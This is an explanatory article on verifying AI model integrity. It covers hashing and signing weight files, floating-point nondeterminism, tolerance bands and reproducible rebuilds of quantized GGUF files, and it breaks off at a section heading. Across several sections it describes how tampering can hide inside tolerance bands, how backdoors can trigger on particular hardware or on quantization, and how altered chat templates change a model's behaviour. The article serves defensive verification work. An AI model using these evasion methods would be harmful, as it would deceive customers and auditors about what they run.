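# Exact-Match Checks and Tolerance Bands for Verifying AI Model Integrity

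## What an integrity check compares, and why honest runs differ

An integrity check tests whether an AI model's weights, computation or output match what its supplier promised. Usually, a customer is paying for access to a named language model through an API, a connection that takes in text and sends text back. The model runs on the seller's machines, where the customer can't see it, and a different model's answers would also be fluent. The customer wants to know whether the named model produced the answers, and whether anyone had altered the model first.

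*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides grounds for the doubt. It examines "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. Zhang and colleagues traced 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints, each a single model as sold by one of three services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which infers a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a lower score shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official model, but doesn't show why, and that a fingerprint matching another model is only probabilistic evidence of substitution.

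A failed check can result from a bug rather than fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the software from choosing the most likely next words, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. To settle such questions, two parties need a written specification of the weights, numerical precision and settings for choosing words. The prover is the party that ran or supplied the model, and the verifier tests the prover's claim against the specification.

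### Bytes and arithmetic

A verifier can check a model's stored weights, its forward passes, the tokens (words or pieces of words) it generates, and its training steps. Stored weights are the numbers that training produced, saved in a file, and every unaltered copy of that file has the same bytes. A forward pass runs an input through the model's layers once, producing intermediate numbers called activations and then a score for each possible next token. A sampling rule uses those scores to pick the tokens the model generates. A training step runs a forward pass, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights.

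The weights file is fixed data. The other three are results of arithmetic, so a verifier has to redo the arithmetic to check them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its auditing system for cloud training on this distinction, checking stored records for identical bytes and recomputed values only for closeness. A saved result is also fixed data, but identical bytes show only that nobody has changed the record since the prover saved it, not that the recorded number was right.

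What a pass means also depends on what the check compares. If the verifier reproduces the activations that the prover hands over, this establishes that the model produces those activations when run over the text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could compose any text, run the model over it and submit correct activations.

The standard tool for checking fixed data is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short digest (256 bits for SHA-256). The same data always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives an unpredictably different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two different inputs with the same digest is infeasible. A verifier who has the promised file's digest can therefore check a copy by hashing it and comparing the digests. For the very large arrays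 inside a model, Jin and colleagues split each array into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the GPU (the processor that runs the model), and then hash the list of chunk digests. The final digest therefore depends on every chunk and on their order.

Hashes can cover computation as well. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes hashing one array from late in the calculation, such as the last layer's output at the last token of a long text. Nearly all the earlier computation feeds into that array, so it serves as a fingerprint of the whole run. However, two arrays that differ only in the last digit of one number have digests as unlike as those of two unrelated arrays. An exact-match check passes only if two results are identical bit for bit, so it is usable only where honest parties get identical bits, and on ordinary hardware they often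 don't.

### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store most model arithmetic as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After each operation the hardware rounds the result to fit. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate the consequence with a toy decimal format that has one significant digit. In it, whole numbers up to 10 are exact, and larger ones round to the nearest ten. Take 7 + 4 − 5:

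- From the left, 7 + 4 = 11, which rounds to 10, and 10 − 5 = 5.
- From the right, 4 − 5 = −1, and 7 − 1 = 6.

Every step in both calculations is correctly rounded, but the answers differ because the first order produces a large intermediate number, and rounding that number drops a digit. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. The formats computers use keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and that adding up a list of eight numbers, shuffled ten thousand times, gives 102 different totals.

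A neural network's computation consists largely of such sums. Each entry in the product of two matrices is the sum of a long list of terms. A GPU splits the list among many small processors, then combines their partial sums. The order in which the GPU adds the terms is called the reduction order. Most differences between honest runs occur because something changed that order.

### What changes the order

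Batch size is the cause of differences that a customer is most likely to encounter. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs choose how to divide a sum based on the size of the input, so the same request can go through a different reduction order depending on what else arrived at that moment. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU and got the same bits every time, but computing the first row of a large batch alone gave different numbers from computing it with the rest. The server's results are repeatable if all its inputs are the same, but they seem random to a customer, who cannot see the other customers' requests.

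Software also adds variation through the choice of kernel, the GPU program that carries out one operation. Libraries hold many kernels for matrix multiplication, and some systems choose among them by autotuning, which means timing the candidates and keeping the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran one such search on three kinds of Nvidia GPU. The search chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single device changed the choice for one shape in nine, because candidates with nearly equal speeds changed order between timings. Software upgrades can also change results, though not consistently. Cankaya found that upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while upgrading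 from 12.8 to 12.9 on the A100 GPU did not change them.

The type of chip can also change the results. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, add in an order that the hardware fixes, and both that order and the internal rounding differ between generations. Cooper and colleagues ran identical inputs in seven matrix shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using Nvidia's standard library, and no shape gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. But Cankaya got identical results from GPUs of the same model, using A100s at different cloud companies.

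The number format determines how large rounding errors can be. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24. Cooper and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which models using BF16 answered the same mathematics problems under 12 hardware and batch configurations, always choosing the most likely token. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Rounding errors are tiny, but they can tip a near tie between two candidate tokens, after which the model continues from a different text.

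All of these causes are settings, and a run repeats exactly when they are fixed. Atomic additions can make two runs differ even when nothing has changed, because each processor adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order can vary. The practical effect of this was long overstated. Thinking Machines report that a typical language model's forward pass contains no atomic additions, and Cankaya, testing many models, found them only in certain kernels that unpack quantized weights (weights stored with fewer bits per number). Some kernels used in training still have them. For everything else, Cankaya concludes that a verifier can expect the same bits if they know the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the work was split among GPUs and the batch size. The verifier wouldn't need to know the batch size if the kernels' results didn't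 depend on it.

Some differences that look like arithmetic effects have other causes. Cooper and colleagues at one point saw up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between GPUs because the model's template inserts the current date into the prompt and the test had run past midnight.

### Seventy-five platforms, one picture

Before most of this work on language models, Schlögl and colleagues ran the same trained image classifiers on 75 hardware combinations, 64 based on CPUs and 11 on GPUs, and compared the output class probabilities bit for bit. A single model given a single input produced up to 26 different outputs. On CPUs, the main causes were how many numbers the chip could process in one instruction and how many cores shared the work. On GPUs, the software timed several convolution algorithms before the first run and used the fastest. Its choice could change between sessions, and one GPU returned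 four distinct outputs when given the same input in 33 fresh sessions.

The label rarely changed between platforms, so a check that compares labels would pass nearly all of them, while comparing probabilities bit for bit would flag many of them for tampering. But comparing labels is too coarse for much use, because a slightly altered model also labels most pictures correctly. The same team had also shown earlier that someone can deliberately construct inputs whose label changes from one machine to another.

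### The tolerance band

The common way out is to measure how far apart two results are. The verifier picks a distance *d* and a threshold τ, and accepts if

*d*(result, reference) ≤ τ.

For arrays of numbers, *d* is often the relative error, which is the length of the difference between the two arrays divided by the length of the reference. The accepted range is the tolerance band. An exact match is the special case in which τ is zero.

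A band can fail in two ways, by rejecting an honest run or by accepting a tampered one. Suppose a verifier has ten honest runs at distances of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 (in thousandths, say), and ten tampered runs at 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 50. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Threshold τ | Honest runs rejected | Tampered runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
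| 3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 9 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Raising τ reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. No value of τ eliminates both, because the two groups overlap between 4 and 9. Separating the groups would require a better distance measure or less variation among honest runs.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports the same overlap in a real system that answers questions and compares answers by similarity of meaning. With τ at 0.608, the check rejected 1 of 45 honest pairs (2.2%) and accepted 1 of 105 mismatched ones (1.0%), but the mismatched pairs were answers to different questions, which any sensible distance tells apart. When the prover instead submitted a confident falsehood about the question asked, the check accepted 27 of 29. A prover that knew τ and picked whichever of three candidates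 was closest to its own trial run passed 13 times out of 15. Re-running the system more often didn't help, because more samples measure the distance more precisely without changing it. The same reasoning applies to comparisons of activations, but the rates won't transfer, because the trials are few and the distance is crude, reflecting what a text is about more than whether it is true.

If a random fault produces deviations that are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the share that falls within a tolerance band of ±τ is 2Φ(τ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. That share is 68% when τ equals σ and 8% when τ is a tenth of σ. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses an expression of this form to bound its false acceptances. An adversary who knows τ can choose a deviation just inside the band, so a false-acceptance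 rate measured on random faults gives no assurance against deliberate changes. The set of deliberate changes that a check accepts in this way is called its slack.

Narrow tolerance bands can be hard for a dishonest prover to exploit. *TAO* (2025), a scheme that checks a network operation by operation, found typical differences between devices of only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at each operation. A prover staying within bands of that width would have to coordinate a great many tiny deviations to change the final answer.

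### Who might cheat

How much deviation a verifier can tolerate depends on the provider's motives. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model wants to save money. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists its options as running a smaller or quantized model, stopping early, and reusing old results. Resellers have the same incentive, and The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) relays a warning that grey-market services may advertise a leading model and deliver a lesser one. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partial substitution, in which the provider sends only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model but bills for the advertised one throughout. Honest providers also differ in far more than rounding, because they choose their own sampling settings and hidden instructions. The verifier has to decide which of those choices count as honest before setting any threshold.

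A supplier that alters a model's weights wants to change how the model behaves. For example, it might plant a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains some trigger. The altered model costs as much to run as the original and may act identically on nearly every input, so neither price nor ordinary testing reveals the change. A verifier can detect it by comparing the file's hash with the original's, if a trusted party has published that hash. But if the supplier was hired to train the model further, there is no trusted hash of the result, so the verifier has to check the training.

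The last adversary is a party that complies only when detection is likely. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell called this a covert adversary in 2010, and Cankaya applies their idea to rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development. The owner of the chips reports what they computed, and an inspector re-runs a sample. Such an owner might hide messages in the outputs or slip unreported work into a batch. If a fraction *p* of its records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand and 3,200 checks, that is about 96%. The formula assumes that every false record fails when checked. If the tolerance band accepts a share β of the false records, *p*(1 − β) replaces *p* in the formula. If the owner can keep every false record inside the band, the chance of detection is zero, however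 many records the inspector checks.

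## Checking weight files by hash

A verifier who checks a weights file by its hash needs a trustworthy source for the expected digest. If the digest sits on the download page, an attacker who can replace the file can probably edit the page too. Model signing deals with this by having the publisher sign the digests with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check whether the publisher issued them.

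Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for such signatures. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends the same format and reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. The publisher hashes every file in the release: the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and anything else that ships with them.
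2. The publisher lists the files and their digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
3. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature on the manifest.
4. The recipient hashes the files on their own disk and compares each digest with the one in the manifest. A single mismatch fails the model.

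A single signature over the whole list also lets users detect a mix of files from different releases. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's configuration, and every signature would still be valid.

Checking a weight file by hash needs no tolerance, because copying a file involves no arithmetic and so no rounding. A correct copy matches the original exactly, and allowing small differences would only let altered files pass. A mismatch may come from a broken download, the wrong version or tampering. The digest doesn't show which, but the recipient would want to reject the file in all three cases.

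In practice, the gaps are in which files the signature covers and when the recipient checks them. Publishers often sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines an attack through the unsigned files, such as the template that wraps a user's message before it reaches the model. Altering the template can change the model's behavior without changing the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents this attack, but open model hubs rarely do so because they treat templates as code that people may edit.

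Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes how servers usually download model weights at start-up from an address whose contents can change, without checking them. Publishers have begun to sign their models, but checking at this point is still manual. It need not delay delivery much, since hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Even if a server checks the files at start-up, another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards, and CoSAI advises verifying just before the model loads into memory. The verifier should also pin the digest of the version they want, because a signature alone would pass any older release signed by the same publisher.

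### What a valid signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows that these are the files the publisher signed, but the files may still be bad. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If the publisher's own training planted a backdoor, the signature will still be valid.

Testing the model's behaviour has the opposite weakness. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", because no amount of testing shows what a file is. It also describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an experiment. The altered model disclosed a project's credentials when triggered, and the researchers thought that almost nothing a company normally runs would detect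 this. A recipient with Alibaba's digest would have detected the altered file at once, but the digest would not have helped if the backdoor had been in Alibaba's original.

A model with a valid hash can still behave differently on different platforms. Rounding differences between platforms are normally harmless, but someone who prepares the weights can exploit them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that misbehaved only in a chosen computing environment, and every formal verification tool they tested failed to detect it. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, made image classifiers label a chosen picture differently on different Nvidia GPUs. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, produced a language model that was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as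 on others.

In each case the bytes are the same on every machine, so the hash check correctly passes. But the safety audit doesn't carry over, because its results depend on both the file and the environment. An auditor should therefore record both. Möller and colleagues also found that their attack on one classifier failed on one pair of devices, which computed identical bits. Making inference repeat exactly on the audited and deployed machines would close this particular gap.

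### Quantized files from a third party

People often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Full-precision models need a lot of memory, so people who run models on their own machines usually download a quantized version. A common format for quantized models is GGUF, which the open-source program llama.cpp uses. Someone other than the developer usually makes the GGUF file. Quantizing changes the bytes, so the developer's signature on the original doesn't cover the new file.

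CoSAI advises whoever transforms a model to sign the result. The signature identifies who made the file but doesn't show what they did to the weights, since a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a tampered file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies the obvious remedy, re-derivation, in which an outsider repeats the quantization from the signed original weights and compares the result with the published file. Ordinary software is already checked this way. Debian, a Linux distribution, has made over 96% of its packages reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them from source and get the same bytes.

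For this to work, the outsider must know everything that affects the output. Liu and Tsai write the quantized file as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where

- *W* is the full-precision weights;
- θ is the recipe, meaning which number format each tensor (array of weights) gets;
- *C* is the calibration file, or importance matrix, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text;
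- *M* is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and template;
- *E* is the environment: the quantizer's version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

The environment matters because quantizers for the common formats use a floating-point search to choose how to compress the weights. The quantizer divides the weights into blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then replaces every weight with a small whole number, called a code, so that the weight is roughly scale × code (some formats add an offset). With four bits there are sixteen possible codes. The search looks for the scale that gives the smallest error over the block, counting errors more heavily for the weights that *C* marks as important.

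Many processors can compute *a* × *b* + *c* as one fused operation that rounds once at the end, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some compilers fuse these operations by default, which is called contraction. In a toy format with two significant digits, computing 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.1 in separate steps rounds 2.21 to 2.2 and gives 0.1, while the fused operation gives 0.11. A difference like this can decide between two nearly tied candidate scales, and a new scale can change the codes throughout the block. So two honest people can quantize the same weights with the same program and publish different files.

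### None of 198

Liu and Tsai counted how many published files an outsider could re-derive from what the publisher discloses. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferring the popular four-bit format Q4_K_M, and read its header. A file passed if the source weights and any calibration file were available and the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and environment.

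None of the 198 files passed. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its metadata alone. The publisher could still have written the details on the model card, the page that describes the model. Liu and Tsai scanned all 198 cards and found 19 that listed the llama.cpp release and one that listed partial build flags. No card listed the compiler, the processor architecture or the contraction setting.

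For 148 repositories (75%), the missing record was the only obstacle. That is an upper estimate because it counts the public weights of a repository's declared base model as source material, and for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights. If the repository itself has to hold a full-precision GGUF file, 111 (56%) had the source material. The record matters more for the 154 files whose format uses a scale search, because every such format that Liu and Tsai tested came out differently under default builds. They didn't establish that the environment matters for the other 44, which failed because the protocol requires a record for every file.

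The zero is therefore a finding about disclosure, and the files may still be possible to rebuild. A verifier can guess the environment, and if the hashes match, the guess was right, since an accidental match is practically impossible. If they don't match, the verifier can't tell whether the file was tampered with or the guess was wrong. Liu and Tsai's own rebuilds show that guessing works for at least three of the 198 files. Nobody has measured how often it works for the rest.

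### What it took to rebuild the files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, two formats from each of four of the repositories. All four repositories come from one publisher, who discloses the full-precision file, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release, which is more than most publishers disclose. The table gives the number of tensors that matched bit for bit, first using only the card's information and then adding the publisher's recipe.

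| File | Card alone (x86) | Recipe added (x86) | Recipe added, contraction off (Arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | not needed | not needed |
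| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | not needed | not needed; 141 matched |

The card alone was enough to reproduce one of the eight files. The first thing missing was the recipe, which specifies the format of each tensor. "Q4_K_M" names a mixture of formats, and for the Qwen3.5 models the publisher had kept certain tensors at higher precision than llama.cpp's standard mixture does. A verifier can copy the recipe from the file's header. For the smallest model, the card's format name reproduced none of the 23 published versions, and adding the recipe reproduced all 23. For IBM's granite-4.2-3b, adding the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

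The second was the contraction setting. In the releases that made the Qwen3.5 files, default builds contract on Arm processors but not on x86. A verifier on x86 therefore gets the right setting by default, but one on Arm has to switch contraction off. With the recipe and the setting supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 and five on Arm.

Two of the Arm failures were each caused by a single tensor. The two kinds of processor stored different codes for the tensor's all-zero blocks, although every code stood for zero. The exact-match check therefore rejected two rebuilds that were numerically identical to the published files. These false rejections could be avoided without a tolerance if the quantizer wrote all-zero blocks in one agreed way or the publisher recorded which kind of processor it used.

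The 7B model's Q4_K_M file, which failed on both platforms, is more troubling. It was made with an older llama.cpp release that tailors its code to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced the file. The original was probably made in an environment they didn't try, but an outside checker couldn't distinguish that from tampering.

They also tested the steps before quantization. For one further model, converting the developer's original files to full-precision GGUF reproduced the publisher's file bit for bit. Recomputing the calibration file from the sample text that the card links to gave the right structure, but none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000, which was enough to change 141 of 335 tensors when they quantized with the recomputed file. A publisher therefore has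 to release the calibration file itself, with its hash, rather than only link to the sample text.

Seven out of eight is a good result, but the publisher supplied nearly everything for these files, so it doesn't establish a rate for GGUF files in general. It does show that the only missing information is a list of formats, a version number and a compiler setting.

The setting could also stop being a problem for new files. Developers had already traced the differences to contraction, and in July 2026 one of them proposed that llama.cpp turn it off for quantization. Liu and Tsai confirmed the effect by quantizing one model into four formats on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine. Three of the four formats differed between the machines with default builds, but all four matched with contraction off. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose only 0.06% with contraction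 off, from 10.744 to 10.750, and the standard error was nearly as large as the rise. That result comes from one small model, one format and one body of text, but nothing about the change suggests a larger loss elsewhere. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

### Accepting close rebuilds instead

Until publishers record their environments, a verifier could accept a rebuild that is close but not identical. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering such a tolerance band would let through. They converted the codes back into ordinary weights and measured each weight's change as a fraction of σ, the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor.

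To measure honest variation, they compared the default Arm build of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the version made with contraction off. Only 0.22% of the weights differed, half of them by less than 0.014σ. To simulate tampering, they moved codes by one step, the smallest change a code allows, at places spread evenly through the file. A typical step was 0.27σ, about twenty times the median honest difference. Editing fewer weights doesn't make each edit smaller, so the two kinds of change are fairly easy to tell apart by size.

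The test therefore counts the share of weights that moved by more than 0.1σ. This share varies a lot between honest pairs of environments. It was 0.018% between the two Arm builds, and 0.13 to 0.19% between the reference and an x86 build tailored to its own processor. A verifier who doesn't know where a file came from has to allow for the noisiest pair, so Liu and Tsai set the threshold at 0.19%. The test raised no alarm on the five pairs they had used to set the threshold, but that was guaranteed. It also raised none on the one published file they had held back, though one file is thin evidence about false rejections. It flagged every tampered copy with at least 0.2% of its weights edited.

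Differences below that level pass the check, which leaves room for tampering. The model has about 1.1 billion weights in this format, and 0.19% of them is about 2.1 million. An honest file from the quiet Arm pair uses only 0.2 million of that allowance, so a cheat who works on that platform can use the rest. Liu and Tsai put the total at about 2 million one-step edits, and it grows if the verifier has to allow for more environments. If the verifier knows which pair of environments is involved but can't reproduce the publisher's build, the total falls to about 200,000 for the quiet pair. On the noisiest pairs, the test detected edits reliably only when they affected about 0.1% of the weights, which leaves room for around a million.

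Counting edits misses a handful of large ones, so a second statistic measures the largest change to any single weight. Honest files reached at most 2.36σ. Moving one code as far as possible gave at least 2.40σ in every trial, so a single extreme edit failed the check. To pass both tests, a cheat must keep the edits few and small. But the gap between 2.36σ and 2.40σ is narrow, and the 2.36σ maximum comes from a few environment pairs and one family of models, so another honest environment could easily exceed that maximum.

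All these figures assume that edits are placed at random. An adversary who chose the locations carefully could hide about 4.7 million edits, though only the smallest ones available. A targeted edit passed all the statistical checks and still changed the next word the model produced. An edit's harm depends on its target as well as its size, so reducing the allowed size doesn't remove the problem. Liu and Tsai therefore use the statistics to measure the risk and rely on exact re-derivation for protection, because any edit changes the hash when every honest rebuild has the same bits.

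In the proposed scheme, whoever quantizes the model signs a manifest listing the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the environment and any other inputs. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and post their results to a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Ordinary users read the log, and one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file.

Rebuilding only a random sample would be cheaper, but it works worst against the attacks that matter most. Suppose the file has *N* units, the attacker has altered *m* of them and the verifier rebuilds *k* at random. The chance of hitting at least one altered unit is

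*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This lies between 1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*) and *km*/*N*, so the work needed for a given chance of detection grows as *N*/*m*. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million units of 256 weights. If the attacker altered 100 of them, a 95% chance of detection takes somewhere between 260,000 and 810,000 rebuilt units. If the attacker altered one, it takes 95% of the file. The verifier also has to confirm that the source weights behind each unit are genuine, and with an ordinary hash that means downloading all 14 GB of them. By then a full rebuild is little extra trouble.

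Exact re-derivation cannot detect malicious behavior planted in the source model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that a full-precision model can appear harmless but become malicious when converted to GGUF. The quantizer works correctly in that case, so a rebuild matches exactly. A calibration file chosen in bad faith would also pass the check, because the manifest specifies only which file the quantizer used.

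### Recording error bounds

Sharif (2026) uses a tolerance check in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft describes a chain of signed records from training data to individual answers. The record for a quantized model holds the hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. It also gives the largest error and the mean squared error between the original and quantized weights for each layer. A verifier should reject a file whose errors exceed the threshold for its quantization method, which the draft lets implementers choose.

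The proposal has no official standing so far. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual on 31 March 2026, and it was due to expire on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite a second version, dated 26 August 2026, which is still an individual submission outside any IETF stream. Internet drafts last six months at most, so the second version will expire in late February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

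Unlike re-derivation, checking error bounds doesn't require the calibration file or the build environment, because the verifier compares the quantized file directly with its source. The check would work today for many of the repositories that fail Liu and Tsai's test. It can expose a file made from a quite different model, or a layer that someone has changed heavily. The verifier should recompute the errors, though, because the figures in the record are the quantizer's own claims. The draft's sample record, for example, lists a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003 for the same layer. This is impossible, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is 0.00000144. The figures are presumably placeholders, but the record could still have been signed with them in it.

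The bounds are much weaker against careful tampering than the band that Liu and Tsai tested. Two honest rebuilds differ in a fraction of a percent of the weights, but quantization puts a rounding error on nearly every weight, and the bounds can detect edits only if they stand out against all of that error. As a rough calculation, suppose that the codes are a distance *s* apart and that the rounding errors are spread evenly between −*s*/2 and *s*/2. The honest mean squared error is then *s*²/12, or about 0.083*s*². Moving 0.2% of the codes one step in random directions adds 0.002*s*², which raises the error by 2.4%. A threshold that has to suit every layer of every model quantized by one method could hardly be tight enough to detect that increase. Bounding the largest error works no better, because the coarsest block in a layer sets the largest error and edits in finer blocks can stay below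 it.

The draft lists as a threat a model that looks benign in full precision but shows adversarial behaviour once quantized. If the quantizer ran without tampering on a poisoned source, the errors are normal, and neither the error bounds nor a rebuild can reveal the poisoning. The tool's hash doesn't make a rebuild possible, because it identifies one binary, and a verifier on another platform needs the compiler and settings to build an equivalent. Liu and Tsai recommend that the IETF work add the calibration file and the environment to the record, which would let a verifier replace the error bound with an exact comparison.

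## Making a re-run match bit for bit

When a verifier re-runs a model, one sum that rounds differently is enough to change the hash, just as it is when someone rebuilds a quantized file. There are three ways to get identical bits, and real systems often combine them. The prover can use software that always adds numbers in the same order. The two parties can agree to use identical hardware and software. Or the prover can run whatever is fastest and record the settings, so that the verifier can reproduce the rounding later, if necessary by simulating the GPU.

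### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is batch-invariant if the bits it computes for one request don't depend on the rest of the batch. Using kernels without this property, Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

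Only three operations in a typical forward pass add up long lists, so only those need new kernels. In normalization, which rescales each token's activations, a single processor computes the whole sum for a token, however many tokens are waiting. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention, in which each token draws on all the earlier ones, is harder because the sum grows with the text and the GPU has to divide it to stay busy. In ordinary kernels, the number of pieces depends on the current load, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be divided into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines fix the size of the pieces instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232 regardless of load.

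The usual figure for the slowdown is 20%. Cankaya cites it as a loss of throughput, but Thinking Machines measured it for the matrix multiplication kernel alone, against Nvidia's standard library, cuBLAS. In their test of a whole server, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, a 38% loss of throughput, though they hadn't tried hard to optimize the code. *LLM-42* reports a batch-invariant matrix kernel that ran 63% slower than cuBLAS. It also reports that adding one request that needed determinism to ten ordinary ones roughly halved the server's output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

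Later systems have much less overhead. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, and its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal. DeepSeek uses two attention kernels to generate text. One gives each sequence to a single processor, and the other spreads a sequence over several processors when some would otherwise be idle. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits in the output.

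In tests on other models, Xin, Feng and colleagues' *Detent* (2026) found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Those modes keep one conservative kernel for each operation, an approach that LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) bases on Thinking Machines' work. But many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and with those the batch changes the result only by changing which kernel the server picks. Xin and colleagues analyzed the selection code to find the few values that let the batch affect that choice, then fixed them before serving began. There were six such values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers' system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

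With fixed-order kernels, the prover has to disclose the weights, the hardware, the kernels and any fixed values, but not the traffic. A different set of fixed values can change the answers, so a provider that retunes its server for new traffic has to record which set it used for each request.

### Where a deterministic mode falls short

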